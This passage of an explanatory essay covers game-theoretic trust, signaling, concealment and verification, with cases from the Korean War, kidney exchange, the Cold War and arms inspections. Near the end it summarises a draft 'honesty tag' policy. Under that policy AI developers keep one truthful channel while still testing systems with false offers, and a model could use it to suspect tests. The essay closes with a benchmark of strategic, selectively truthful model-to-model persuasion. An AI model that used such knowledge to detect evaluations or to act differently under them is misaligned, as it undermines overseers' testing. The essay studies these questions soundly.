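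Slantchev uses the model to explain China's conduct in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China wanted to stop them and issued warnings, but it hid its military preparations. It moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea along mountain roads. Men and equipment stayed hidden by day, and any unit that had to march in daylight stood still when aircraft passed over. In late November, American commanders estimated the Chinese force at about 70,000 troops at most. They launched an offensive on 24 November, and a huge Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

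The economist Thomas Schelling had found it hard to explain why China hid its army, because an open show of force might have stopped the American advance without a war. On Slantchev's account, China gave up some chance of deterring the Americans to improve its chances in battle if deterrence failed. A visible army would have been exposed to air attack, and the Americans might have brought in more forces to meet it.

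Some historians think China wanted to fight. If so, it had no reason to show its strength and wasn't facing the dilemma in Slantchev's model. Either way, the Americans were wrong to treat the lack of visible preparations as evidence that China wouldn't fight.

The same reasoning may explain why states make secret defensive alliances. A secret alliance can't deter an attacker, but it also doesn't prompt the attacker to arm or look for allies of its own, as a public one would. Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis, because their open politics make it hard to hide how determined they are to fight.

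### Hiding resources to keep more of them

An agent can also gain by hiding resources that it would otherwise have to share. Suppose Tom has 10 loads of hay and Ines has 10 loads of compost. Each farm's yield is its hay multiplied by its compost. The farmers agree to split all the hay and all the compost evenly, which is also how they would trade at market prices. If they are honest, each gets 5 loads of hay, 5 loads of compost and a yield of 25.

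Now suppose Tom hides 4 loads of hay. They split the other 6 evenly, so he ends up with 7 loads of hay and 5 of compost, for a yield of 35. Ines gets 3 loads of hay and 5 of compost, for a yield of 15. The total yield is the same, but they have missed a chance for both to gain by trading more of Tom's hay for Ines's compost. Tom can't offer that trade without revealing what he hid.

In 1979, Andrew Postlewaite studied exchanges in which agents can hold back some of their goods and consume them. He proved that if a rule for exchanging goods is always Pareto efficient and never leaves anyone worse off than without trade, there are situations in which an agent gains by hiding part of what it owns. *Manipulation via Withholding* (Yi, 1991) extended the result to all Pareto-efficient rules, including ones that can leave agents worse off. It also showed that some agents can still gain by hiding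 goods even if they recover only part of what they hide, for example because hidden hay partly rots.

Two agents can gain jointly if one of them stays out of a market and they pool their goods afterwards. *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) gives an example in which three agents trade two goods at market prices. The first two start with 100 units of each good, and the third starts with 140 of each. When all three trade, the first two together sell 80 units of the first good for 80 units of the second. If one of the two stays out, the first good becomes scarcer and its price doubles, so the other sells 42.5 units of it for 85 units of the second. When the two then pool their goods, they have more of each good than if both had traded.

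Rules that make agents report their preferences truthfully don't solve this problem, because Tom can be honest about how he values hay and still hide some in the barn. His lie is also safer than exaggerating, because if he claimed to have 14 loads, he would have to deliver hay he didn't have.

### Hospitals that keep their easiest matches

Researchers have estimated the losses from withheld resources in kidney exchange. Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but whose blood or tissue is incompatible with theirs. Two such pairs can swap donors. In the United States, national platforms arrange swaps between hospitals, but hospitals can also arrange them among their own patients.

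Most hospitals that use a national platform also arrange some exchanges elsewhere, although the platforms' designers originally assumed that each hospital would either submit all its pairs or stay out. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) studied data on every American kidney exchange from 2008 to 2014 and found that 62% of the transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the three largest platforms.

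A pair's value to a platform depends largely on blood type. Suppose there are only types O and A. Type A patients can take a kidney of either type, but type O patients can take only an O kidney. Pairs with an O patient and an A donor are common and hard to match. Pairs with an A patient and an O donor are rarer, and each can swap kidneys with one of the hard-to-match pairs, so that the A patient gets the A kidney and the O patient gets the O kidney.

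Suppose a hospital has two of these valuable pairs, whose tissue types allow them to swap with each other. It can arrange the swap itself and be sure of two transplants. If it submits both pairs to a platform, each patient has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only 1.6 transplants for its own patients. But the platform could produce four transplants in total by matching each pair with a hard-to-match pair from elsewhere, though Agarwal and colleagues estimate just under three with a more realistic model. A hospital that cares only about its own patients therefore keeps the pairs, and patients elsewhere lose at least as many transplants as its own patients gain.

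The records suggest that hospitals often do this. In exchanges within a hospital and outside the main platforms, 22.8% of O donors gave to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the largest platform. Such a transplant can make sense if the patient's immune system would reject almost any other kidney. Patients like that received about half of these transplants at the largest platform, but almost none of those within hospitals.

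Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing the market's problems would add between 240 and 500 transplants a year to the current total of about 800. They put the economic value of each transplant at more than $1 million, counting longer, healthier lives and savings on dialysis.

Only part of this loss comes from hospitals protecting their own patients. A hospital earns between $100,000 and $160,000 in revenue from a transplant, though its profit is probably much smaller, and it has to pay for extra tests, administration and platform fees. The largest platform charged about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant. These costs are small compared with the value of a transplant, but they may be large enough to deter a hospital. Some hospitals also match patients by hand and may miss better exchanges. In most cases Agarwal and colleagues considered, the platforms' poor rewards accounted for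 a significant part of the loss, but not all.

Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth proposed a remedy in 2014. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the platform would consider only exchanges that include every patient whom a hospital could have matched on its own. The hospital with two valuable pairs would still be sure of two transplants if it submitted them, so it would lose nothing by doing so. This works in a simple model with a single round of matching. But Agarwal and colleagues argue that the proposal could be inefficient when patients and donors arrive over time, as they do in practice, because a hospital's reward still wouldn't correspond to what its pairs add to the pool.

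They propose giving hospitals points for each pair they submit, roughly equal to the number of extra transplants the pair makes possible. In the simple model, a hospital would earn about two points for a pair with an A patient and an O donor, and none for a hard-to-match pair. It could spend its points on transplants for its own hard-to-match patients. The law forbids paying for kidneys, but the platform can reward a hospital by choosing its patients from among many similar hard-to-match ones, which doesn't reduce the total number of transplants. Points based only on the number of pairs would not work as well, because hospitals could earn as many by submitting hard-to-match pairs and keeping the others.

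The points only have to make it worthwhile for hospitals to reveal that their pairs exist. Medical tests establish blood and tissue types, so hospitals don't have to be trusted about which pairs are valuable. Better rewards would not remove the costs that put hospitals off, so Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reimbursing hospitals more fully for taking part. Alternatively, regulators could require hospitals to use a national platform, which under certain assumptions would recover most of the lost transplants. Hospitals wouldn't all have to use the same one, since the market is large enough for two or three platforms to work at close to full efficiency.

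## Using costly actions and track records as evidence

Tom can show Ines an inspector's record of how deep his rig drills, but no inspector can certify that he would rather share the work on the ditch than leave it all to her. He may still convince her by doing something that wouldn't be worth doing if he were untrustworthy.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such an action is convincing. In his main example, employers can't tell which job applicants are worth 1 to them and which are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units cost the more productive applicants *y*/2 and the others *y*. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to raise his wage by 1, so he gets no education. A more productive one spends only 0.75 for the same raise, so she gets exactly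 1.5 units. The employers are therefore right to expect educated workers to be more productive.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the applicants this way. Both kinds would meet a requirement below 1 unit, and neither would meet one above 2. Spence concludes that education can separate the applicants only if it costs the more productive ones less. Even that isn't always enough. If colleges offered only courses of 1 unit or 3 units, both kinds would find the short course worth taking and neither would find the long one worth it.

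Signals can also be wasteful. If half the applicants are more productive, half are less productive, and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone 1.5. If employers instead require 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, the less productive get 1 and the more productive keep 1.25 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off than without signaling. But a more productive applicant who skipped education on her own would get only 1.

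### A signal for the ditch

In Spence's example, every applicant gains 1 by seeming productive, so the signal has to cost them different amounts. In the ditch example, the two types of Tom gain different amounts from being trusted, so a signal that costs both the same can work. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) calls such a signal *burned money*.

Suppose Ines is 60% sure that Tom is trustworthy, which is below the 2/3 she needs before she will dig, and Tom knows that she would dig if she were certain of him. If he is trustworthy, being believed is worth 2 to him, because they both dig and he gets 4 instead of 2. If he is untrustworthy, it is worth only 1, because he gets 3 instead of 2 by holding back while she digs. A signal such as a donation to the village therefore separates the types if it costs him between 1 and 2. If Tom makes a donation that costs him 1.5, Ines can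 be sure of him. She then gets 4 instead of 2, and he gains 0.5 overall.

A donation that cost Tom 1.9 would give her no more evidence, so he should choose the cheapest one that works. He is also better off if she doesn't come to expect donations when she doesn't need them. If her trust were already 70%, she would dig without one, and a trustworthy Tom would get the full 4. But if she treated the absence of a donation as a bad sign, he would have to pay for one to keep her trust.

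Now suppose the untrustworthy Tom would get 5 instead of 3 from exploiting Ines. Being believed is then worth 3 to him but only 2 to the trustworthy Tom. Any donation large enough to deter the untrustworthy Tom would also deter the trustworthy one, so no signal that costs both types the same can work. The signal has to cost the untrustworthy Tom more than 3 and the trustworthy Tom less than 2. For example, Tom might lend Ines his tractor for the week. The trustworthy Tom would hardly miss it because he would be digging, but the untrustworthy Tom would miss it badly because he would be working on his own fields.

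### Cooperating on something smaller first

So far only Ines has had doubts. If each farmer doubts the other, both can use cooperation on a smaller job as the signal. Kydd's theory of reassurance is based on this idea.

Suppose the farmers can first clear a short ditch with the same payoffs as the main one, scaled down to a fifth. Each thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is trustworthy. Clearing half of the short ditch is a risk, since the other farmer will probably stay at home. Compared with staying at home, it lowers a trustworthy farmer's expected payoff on the short ditch by 0.28 and an untrustworthy farmer's by 0.34. But a trustworthy neighbour will then trust that farmer on the main ditch, which raises the expected payoff there by 0.4 for a trustworthy farmer and 0.2 for an untrustworthy one. Only trustworthy farmers therefore gain overall from clearing the short ditch,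 so if both turn up, each knows that the other can be trusted on the main ditch.

The first job has to be the right size. If the short ditch were a twentieth of the size of the main one, untrustworthy farmers would clear it too, and neither side would learn anything. If it were half the size, even trustworthy farmers would stay at home. At 20% trust, the short ditch has to be about 12% to 29% of the size of the main one. At 10% trust, the range falls to about 5% to 12%. Kydd concluded that trustworthy players can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

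That condition can fail when exploitation is very profitable. If exploitation yields 5, no first job separates the types when trust is below 20%. Above 20%, some first jobs do, although burning money can't. At 50% trust, with a first ditch as large as the second, a trustworthy farmer loses 0.5 by cooperating and an exploiter loses 2.25, because the exploiter gives up a good chance to exploit someone straight away. Being believed is worth 1 to the trustworthy farmer and 1.5 to the exploiter, so only the trustworthy farmer cooperates.

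In the experiment by Yoder and Haynes, first-round stakes ranged from one fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. A partner's cooperation also raised players' confidence more when it had been riskier. But benign players were less willing to cooperate at high stakes, so pairs of them went on to cooperate most often after medium stakes. The theory correctly predicted which signals work best, but cooperation between benign players failed far more often than predicted.

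### Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War

Kydd used the theory to explain how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the United States. In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles be tied to agreements on long-range weapons and missile defence. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he then agreed to scrap the Oka, a missile the Soviet army had only recently deployed. He and President Ronald Reagan signed the treaty that December. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and the Center for History and New Media notes that the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. In 1988 Gorbachev also began to withdraw from Afghanistan and announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe.

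If the theory is right, American leaders should have ignored Soviet gestures that required little sacrifice and responded to those that required a lot. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, tested this using archives and interviews. The timing largely fits. Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 required little sacrifice, and Reagan continued to think Soviet aims were expansionist until mid-1987. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider that year, largely because of the missile concessions. Two events in 1988 persuaded them: the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and a Communist Party conference at which Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and independent courts.

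But Reagan also gave weight to things that required little or no sacrifice from Gorbachev. He came to regard Gorbachev as a friend over four summits, and he was impressed when people he had put on a list began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until late 1987, didn't change his mind. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he wanted, and that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims.

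Some of this disagreement could be rational. Suppose a benign Soviet Union would make such concessions with 80% probability and a hostile one with 10% probability. An observer who was initially 30% sure that it was benign should become 77% sure, but one who was initially 2% sure should become only 14% sure. Weinberger should still have become slightly more confident that the Soviet Union was benign. But according to Yarhi-Milo, he treated the concessions as irrelevant, perhaps because he judged Gorbachev by his commitment to communism.

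A more serious objection is that the concessions showed weakness rather than goodwill. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that economic decline did much to force the Soviet retreat. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Even at its peak relative to the American economy, in 1970, the Soviet economy was at most 57% as large, by a CIA estimate that most critics consider too high.

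Concessions by a declining state are weaker evidence of friendly intentions, because a hostile one might make them too. If a hostile but struggling Soviet Union had a 60% rather than 10% chance of making concessions, the observer who began with an estimate of 30% should raise it only to 36%. American intelligence analysts took roughly this view in their estimates from 1985 to 1987, concluding that Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West to preserve Soviet power while the economy recovered.

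Weakness explains some of the concessions better than others. A hostile state that needed to save money had good reason to leave Afghanistan, but less reason to propose competitive elections. A belief that the Soviet military was in decline also doesn't explain why Reagan relaxed, since American officials believed until 1989 that it was as strong as ever. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that economic pressure may sometimes change a state's basic goals as well as its tactics. If that happened here, the concessions were good evidence of what the Soviet Union had come to want, even if poverty was the original cause.

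Scholars still disagree about how much trust there was. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust, whereas *Intentions in Great Power Politics* argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that others' intentions are benign. The signals seem to have persuaded Reagan and Shultz, but we can't tell from this case how much the cost of the signals contributed, because the friendships, the reforms and the economic decline all happened at the same time.

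### Starting small

A small first step is useful even when it doesn't fully separate trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones, because it limits what a trustworthy agent can lose. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson tested this in *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006). Subjects played two prisoner's dilemmas in a row with the same partner. The total stakes were fixed, but the split between the two games varied. Pairs did best when most of the stakes were in the second game. A purely selfish player would defect in both games however the stakes were split, so this result depends on some people wanting to cooperate with a partner who does the same.

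An untrustworthy partner may behave well while the stakes are low. Suppose Ines buys seed from Tom, who assures her that it is good. Each sack of good seed earns her 1 and each sack of bad seed loses her 2, so she should buy only if she is at least 2/3 sure the seed is good. A dishonest Tom makes an extra 1 on every sack of bad seed he sells her. Ines is 60% sure that Tom is honest, and is considering buying one sack this year and, if it is good, ten next year.

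If she was certain to place the large order after one good sack, a dishonest Tom would always sell her a good one first. She would then have learned nothing, so she shouldn't place the order. If she was certain not to place it, he would cheat her at once. A good sack would then prove that he was honest, so she should place the order after all. In equilibrium, both of them leave something to chance:

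- A dishonest Tom sells her a good first sack three times in four. Her trust after a good sack is then exactly 2/3.
- After a good sack, she places the large order one time in ten. A dishonest Tom is then indifferent between gaining 1 now and a one-in-ten chance of gaining 10 later.

The first sack is a good purchase for Ines. It turns out well 90% of the time, so she gains 0.7 on average. But a good sack raises her trust that Tom is honest only from 60% to 67%, because a dishonest Tom may also deliver one to get next year's much larger order. If next year's order were for half a sack, a dishonest Tom would cheat her straight away, so one good sack would show that he is honest.

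### What a record of honesty is worth

Spence used job applicants as his example partly because they look for work too rarely to earn a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on the cost of their signals instead. Agents that meet often can judge each other by their track records. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel studied a listener who repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy may also tell the truth for a long time, because doing so makes a later lie more profitable. When enough is at stake, the enemy lies, and the listener never believes him again.

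A long record of honesty is strong evidence only if a dishonest agent would probably have lied by now. Suppose Tom has sold Ines good seed for nine years, and she was 60% sure of him at the start. If a dishonest seller would have had a 20% chance of cheating her each year, she should now be 92% sure of him. If a dishonest seller would have waited for a larger order, she should still be only 60% sure. She should therefore compare what Tom could have gained by lying in the past with what he could gain now. Nine honest sales of one sack are weak evidence that he would be honest when selling a hundred, unless he is averse to lying itself.

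Ines may not need to know whether Tom is honest if he has enough to lose. Suppose he earns 0.3 on each sack of good seed and, as before, 1 more on each sack of bad seed. She buys one sack a year, and each year there is a 90% chance that they will still be trading the next. His future honest sales to her are then worth 2.7 to him. If she unexpectedly orders two sacks once, even a dishonest Tom does better to keep her custom, since cheating would bring him only 2 more. If she orders three, he does better to cheat. A dishonest Tom would also cheat on a single sack if he was about to sell his farm, however good his record was.

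### A policy for being believed by AI systems

Companies that develop AI systems have an unusual track record with those systems. To find out how a system behaves, they put it in many invented situations and tell it things that aren't true. They also choose what it learns from. If a company later offers a system something it wants in return for its help, the system has good reason to suspect another test. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a rough discussion note from the research group Forethought, proposes that companies reserve one channel for honest communication while they continue to deceive systems elsewhere.

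The channel consists of a pair of markers, which Forethought calls *honesty tags*. The company promises not to intentionally deceive a system with anything it places between the tags. It uses them only when a system might doubt a true statement and a lot depends on the system believing it.

- Only designated administrators may use the tags. The company filters them out of everything that users and other staff send to the system, and trains the system to tell them from close imitations.
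- The company logs every use it knows of. A compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter, and the company protects employees who report violations.
- The company includes information about the policy in the system's training data, and doesn't remove evidence that it has broken the policy.
- Systems in public use should understand the policy and bear it in mind when someone offers them a deal. If researchers create a version that doesn't know about the policy, they may not make it false offers of cooperation, even without the tags.
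- The company intends to compensate systems for harm they suffer by helping it, especially if it deceived them. It keeps the systems and the records of such tests so that it can do this later.

The promise about the tags has two exceptions. First, training data may contain the tags around false statements, so that a system can read realistic discussions of them. Second, the company may test a system with false statements between the tags if the system has to withstand any possible input and the tags can't be filtered out, but it must first train that system not to rely on the tags.

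A dishonest company could type the tags as easily as an honest one, so the tags are evidence of honesty only if the company gives something up by keeping them truthful. Under these rules, it would give up some useful experiments, such as testing how a system that doesn't know who trained it responds to a false offer. Forethought thinks a ban on all false offers might require giving up too much, so the ban covers only systems that don't know about the policy. A system may therefore still receive false offers outside the tags.

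Forethought acknowledges other weaknesses. A company could fake the evidence that it follows the policy, although a capable system might tell real internet discussions from invented ones. Publishing the tags would make the policy more believable but would also help outsiders misuse them. The company could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the tags, but a system would probably need outside tools to check it, and the company could tamper with those tools. Filtering may also fail when people run a system on computers the company doesn't control. The draft includes no firm promise of compensation. It also leaves open how the company could change the policy, what counts as a false offer, and whether the company may plant beliefs in a system by retraining it instead of telling it things.

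Sobel's theory also suggests that a company could use the tags honestly for years and then lie once, when a system's cooperation mattered most. Since the company would use the tags only when a lot was at stake, its record would be better evidence than a record of honesty about minor matters. But the company might still gain more by lying in its most important offer than it would lose in later credibility. Forethought mentions that a company could sign a contract to pay penalties for breaking the policy, which would make such a lie more expensive, but the system would still have to believe that the contract was real.

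## Deciding how much to verify

Tom tells Ines that he has planted thirsty crops beside the ditch. If he has, he is the trustworthy type and will clear his half of the ditch. If he hasn't, he will stay on his own fields. Ines can ask the seed merchant whether Tom bought the seed. Suppose the merchant confirms only 95% of true claims, because he forgets to record a few sales, and also confirms 20% of false ones, because some liars bought the seed for another field.

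If Ines starts 50% sure of Tom, she can picture 100 honest neighbours and 100 liars making the same claim. The merchant would confirm it for 95 of the honest ones and 20 of the liars. If he confirms Tom's claim, it is true in 95 cases out of 115, so her trust rises to about 83%. This is above the 2/3 she needs, so she should dig. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also supports Tom, about 90 honest neighbours and 4 liars remain, and her trust rises to about 96%.

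Each pass multiplies the odds that Tom is honest by 95/20, or 4.75. If Ines had started out 20% confident that he was honest, one pass would have raised her confidence to only 54%, and two to 85%.

The second check may be worth making even though the first has already raised Ines's trust in Tom above her threshold. If Tom fails it, her trust drops to 23% and she should stay at home. With the ditch payoffs, the chance to change her mind is worth 0.24 to her on average, so she should make the second check if doing so lowers her payoff by less than that. On the longer ditch, where all ten farmers have to dig, she needs about 95.6% trust in each of the others. That level would just be reached if each of them passed two independent checks. If each passed only one, the chance that all nine were trustworthy would be only 18%.

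These figures assume that a liar who gets past one check is no more likely than other liars to get past the next. Suppose Ines's second witness is the carter who delivered the seed. Like the merchant, he knows only that Tom bought it, so he confirms whatever the merchant confirmed, and her trust stays at 83%. If liars who fooled the merchant instead have a 60% chance of fooling the second witness, her trust rises to 88%. She should therefore choose a second check that would catch the kind of lie the first one misses, such as walking past the field.

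### Checking often enough to deter

Checks can also deter Tom from lying. Suppose the farmers agree to take equal shares of water and to report each week how much they took. If Tom takes extra and hides it, he gains 1 when Ines doesn't find out and loses 4 when she does. If she finds out with probability *d*, his average gain is (1 − *d*) − 4*d* = 1 − 5*d*. Lying no longer benefits him on average once *d* reaches 20%. In general, the probability of detection has to be at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

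The 20% figure holds only if Ines punishes every lie she detects. If she punished only half of them, she would have to detect 40%. If reading Tom's water meter revealed only 80% of his lies, she would have to read it in 25% of weeks to detect 20% of his lies.

Ines also needs a reason to keep checking. Suppose reading the meter costs her 0.2, a lie she misses costs her 3, and a lie she catches costs her only 1. If she expects Tom to be honest, she does better to stay at home. But if he expects that, he lies, and then she should check after all. In the only equilibrium, both act at random:

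- Ines checks 20% of the time, so Tom gains nothing on average by lying.
- Tom lies 10% of the time, so Ines gains nothing on average by checking. A check costs her 0.2 and has a one-in-ten chance of saving her 2.

Ines loses 0.3 a week on average. A harsher penalty would not make Tom lie less often. If he lost 9 instead of 4 when caught, Ines would check only 10% of the time and he would still lie 10% of the time, because how often he lies depends on her losses rather than his. But he would lie less if checking were easier for her. If she lost only 0.1 each time she read the meter, he would lie 5% of the time.

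Ines would do much better if she could commit to checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 result that an inspector who commits to the same random checks can stop the cheating altogether. Each week, Ines might draw one of five balls in front of the village and read the meter if she drew the marked one. Tom would then have nothing to gain by lying, and if he lied anyway, she could deter him by checking very slightly more often. Her average loss would fall from 0.3 to 0.04, all of it from the checks themselves.

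*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that committing to a level of enforcement in advance isn't always in an enforcer's interest. An enforcer who waits can match enforcement to the amount of cheating. Which approach is better depends on how each side responds to the other.

An inspector with few checks is also easier to cheat if the other side can count them. Suppose Ines can read the meter only once in ten weeks, Tom sees her do it, and he wants to lie once. Even if she commits to the best random schedule in von Stengel's model, there is a 64% chance that she uses up her check before the last week. Tom waits for that and then lies safely. With two checks, the chance is 36%. If he couldn't see her checking, two checks in randomly chosen weeks would deter him, because he would face a 20% risk every week.

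### Agreeing on audits in advance

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out how two parties can check less by committing to rules in advance. Before either knows the outcome, they agree when an audit will take place and what one will then pay the other. Under his assumptions, the best contract sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the outcome is bad.

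Suppose Ines lends Tom 40 for seed. The harvest is equally likely to be worth 20, 60 or 100, and only Tom sees it unless Ines pays 5 for an audit. Both care only about their average income. Ines can break even by asking for 52.50 back and auditing only when Tom says he can't pay. If the audit shows that the harvest is worth 20, she gets the 15 that is left after paying for the audit. If it shows that he lied, he forfeits the whole harvest. Tom therefore pays whenever he can, and Ines has to audit only one time in three. If he owed her a share of the harvest instead, he would have a reason to understate both 60 and 100, so she would have to audit every report below 100, which is twice as often.

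Townsend used this reasoning to explain why lenders often ask for a fixed sum, whatever the borrower earns. It may also explain why insurance policies leave small losses uncovered, since then nobody has to verify them.

Ines doesn't have to audit every default. If she audits four in five and accepts a payment of 20 on the rest, she can lower the debt to 52. With a harvest of 60, Tom keeps 8 if he is honest. If he lies, he has a one-in-five chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 8 on average. If a lie could also cost him land worth 110, auditing about one default in five would be enough. Townsend proved that random audits can do better than auditing every default, and he considered this a major criticism of his own simpler contracts.

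Both kinds of contract depend on Ines carrying out the audits. If Tom defaults only when the harvest fails, she learns nothing new from an audit that costs her 5, so she is tempted to skip it. Hvide and Leite, in *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, study lenders who can't bind themselves to audit. They find that debt is still the best contract, but borrowers sometimes default when they could have paid, and lenders are sometimes lenient. This is similar to Tom lying about the water in 10% of weeks.

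### Inspections that expose a state to attack

In the cases so far, checking has taken few resources and has not harmed an honest agent. If this were also true of weapons inspections, states should be able to avoid most arms races. Each could allow enough inspection that the other would be sure to notice cheating in time, so neither would need to trust the other's intentions. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom do this because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help in an attack.

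Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep to the deal. Suppose two states split $100 evenly, and war at even odds would be worth only $30 to each, as in Fearon's example. Each tenth of the other's bases that a state inspects raises its chance of detecting secret weapons by 10 percentage points and its chance of winning a war by 5. If it inspects 40% of the bases, it expects $50 from war, the same as from the deal, and if it inspects more than that, it would rather attack.

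If the other state would gain 1 from secret weapons and lose 4 if caught, inspecting 20% of the bases is enough, and any level between 20% and 40% supports a deal. But if it would gain 4 from secret weapons, the inspectors would have to see half the bases, which is more than is safe. The states could try a different split, but none works if what one state expects from attacking plus what the other expects from expelling the inspectors and arming exceeds what there is to share.

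Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying. A state that agreed to complete openness would then be no weaker than it would be without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003. American intelligence could not have settled the question alone. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and most of the biological programme became known only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

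Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect himself. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but that office also guarded his life. Nearly all the visits his government obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials worry that inspections could endanger the regime.

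American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose they initially saw a 50% chance that Iraq had weapons, and suppose an Iraq with weapons would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If an Iraq without weapons would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction should have raised their estimate to 90%. But if an Iraq without weapons would obstruct inspectors 80% of the time because it feared a coup, their estimate should have risen only to 53%.

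Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq had no reason to refuse even the strictest inspections except the risk that they would help someone plan a coup. That seems too strong, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented this.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so each navy could track the others' through spies and newspapers. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor from outside, because conscripts could return to the ranks and factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have solved this problem, and Britain and France believed that inspections in Germany after 1918 had worked. But Britain didn't want inspectors to see how small its stocks of war material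 had become. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the French might have stopped believing the promise if they had known.

The superpowers' Cold War agreements followed a similar pattern. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Satellites could not reliably track the intermediate-range missiles that the two sides banned in 1987, because these travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans decided that the risk to their own secrets was too great. In the second round of talks, they proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of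 any other missile.

This last case is the best evidence for the theory, because the weapons and the states were the same in both rounds. But Gorbachev had come to power in between and wanted better relations, so the new inspection methods may not have been decisive on their own. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very expensive arms races, though it may not have caused all of that spending.

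### Whether monitoring is the main obstacle

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that whether two sides can monitor a deal matters only if they are willing in principle to make one. Each also wants the best terms for itself, which can prevent them from agreeing. Their willingness may depend on what they want from an agreement. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), governments have used arms control to gain an advantage over rivals as well as to disarm and make war less likely. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so this aim alone doesn't rule out agreements.

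Another objection is that detecting a violation is useless if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a state gains 1 by cheating unpunished and loses 4 when punished, it breaks even at 20% detection, provided every detected violation is punished. If it expects its rival to ignore nine detected violations in ten, it would gain 0.5 on average by cheating even if detection were certain. Better monitoring can't make up for so weak a response, although clearer evidence might make a violation harder to ignore.

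Vaynman's later work gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. This is consistent with the earlier theory, but it means that the difficulty of monitoring isn't enough to predict when states will agree.

States can also change what they need to inspect. Before the Second World War, a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but it would have done far too much damage to civilian economies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, so this problem is common. A neutral inspector could limit its reports to whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to be honest and to keep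 out spies. States could also make disclosure conditional on what the other side commits to.

### Language models with a limited number of checks

An arms inspector may need only a yes or no, but someone reading a job application has to judge many claims at once, including some that nobody can check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests how AI language models handle this problem in a game called MixTalk.

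One model, the sender, is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car. Each fact has a score from 0 to 4. Half of the facts are checkable, such as a car's service record, and the rest are not, such as how gently the owner drove it. The sender chooses which scores to state, with a small penalty for each, and adds a short persuasive note. The receiver may then check between two and eight claims, depending on the version. Checks also carry a penalty and can be unreliable. Finally, the receiver estimates all the scores.

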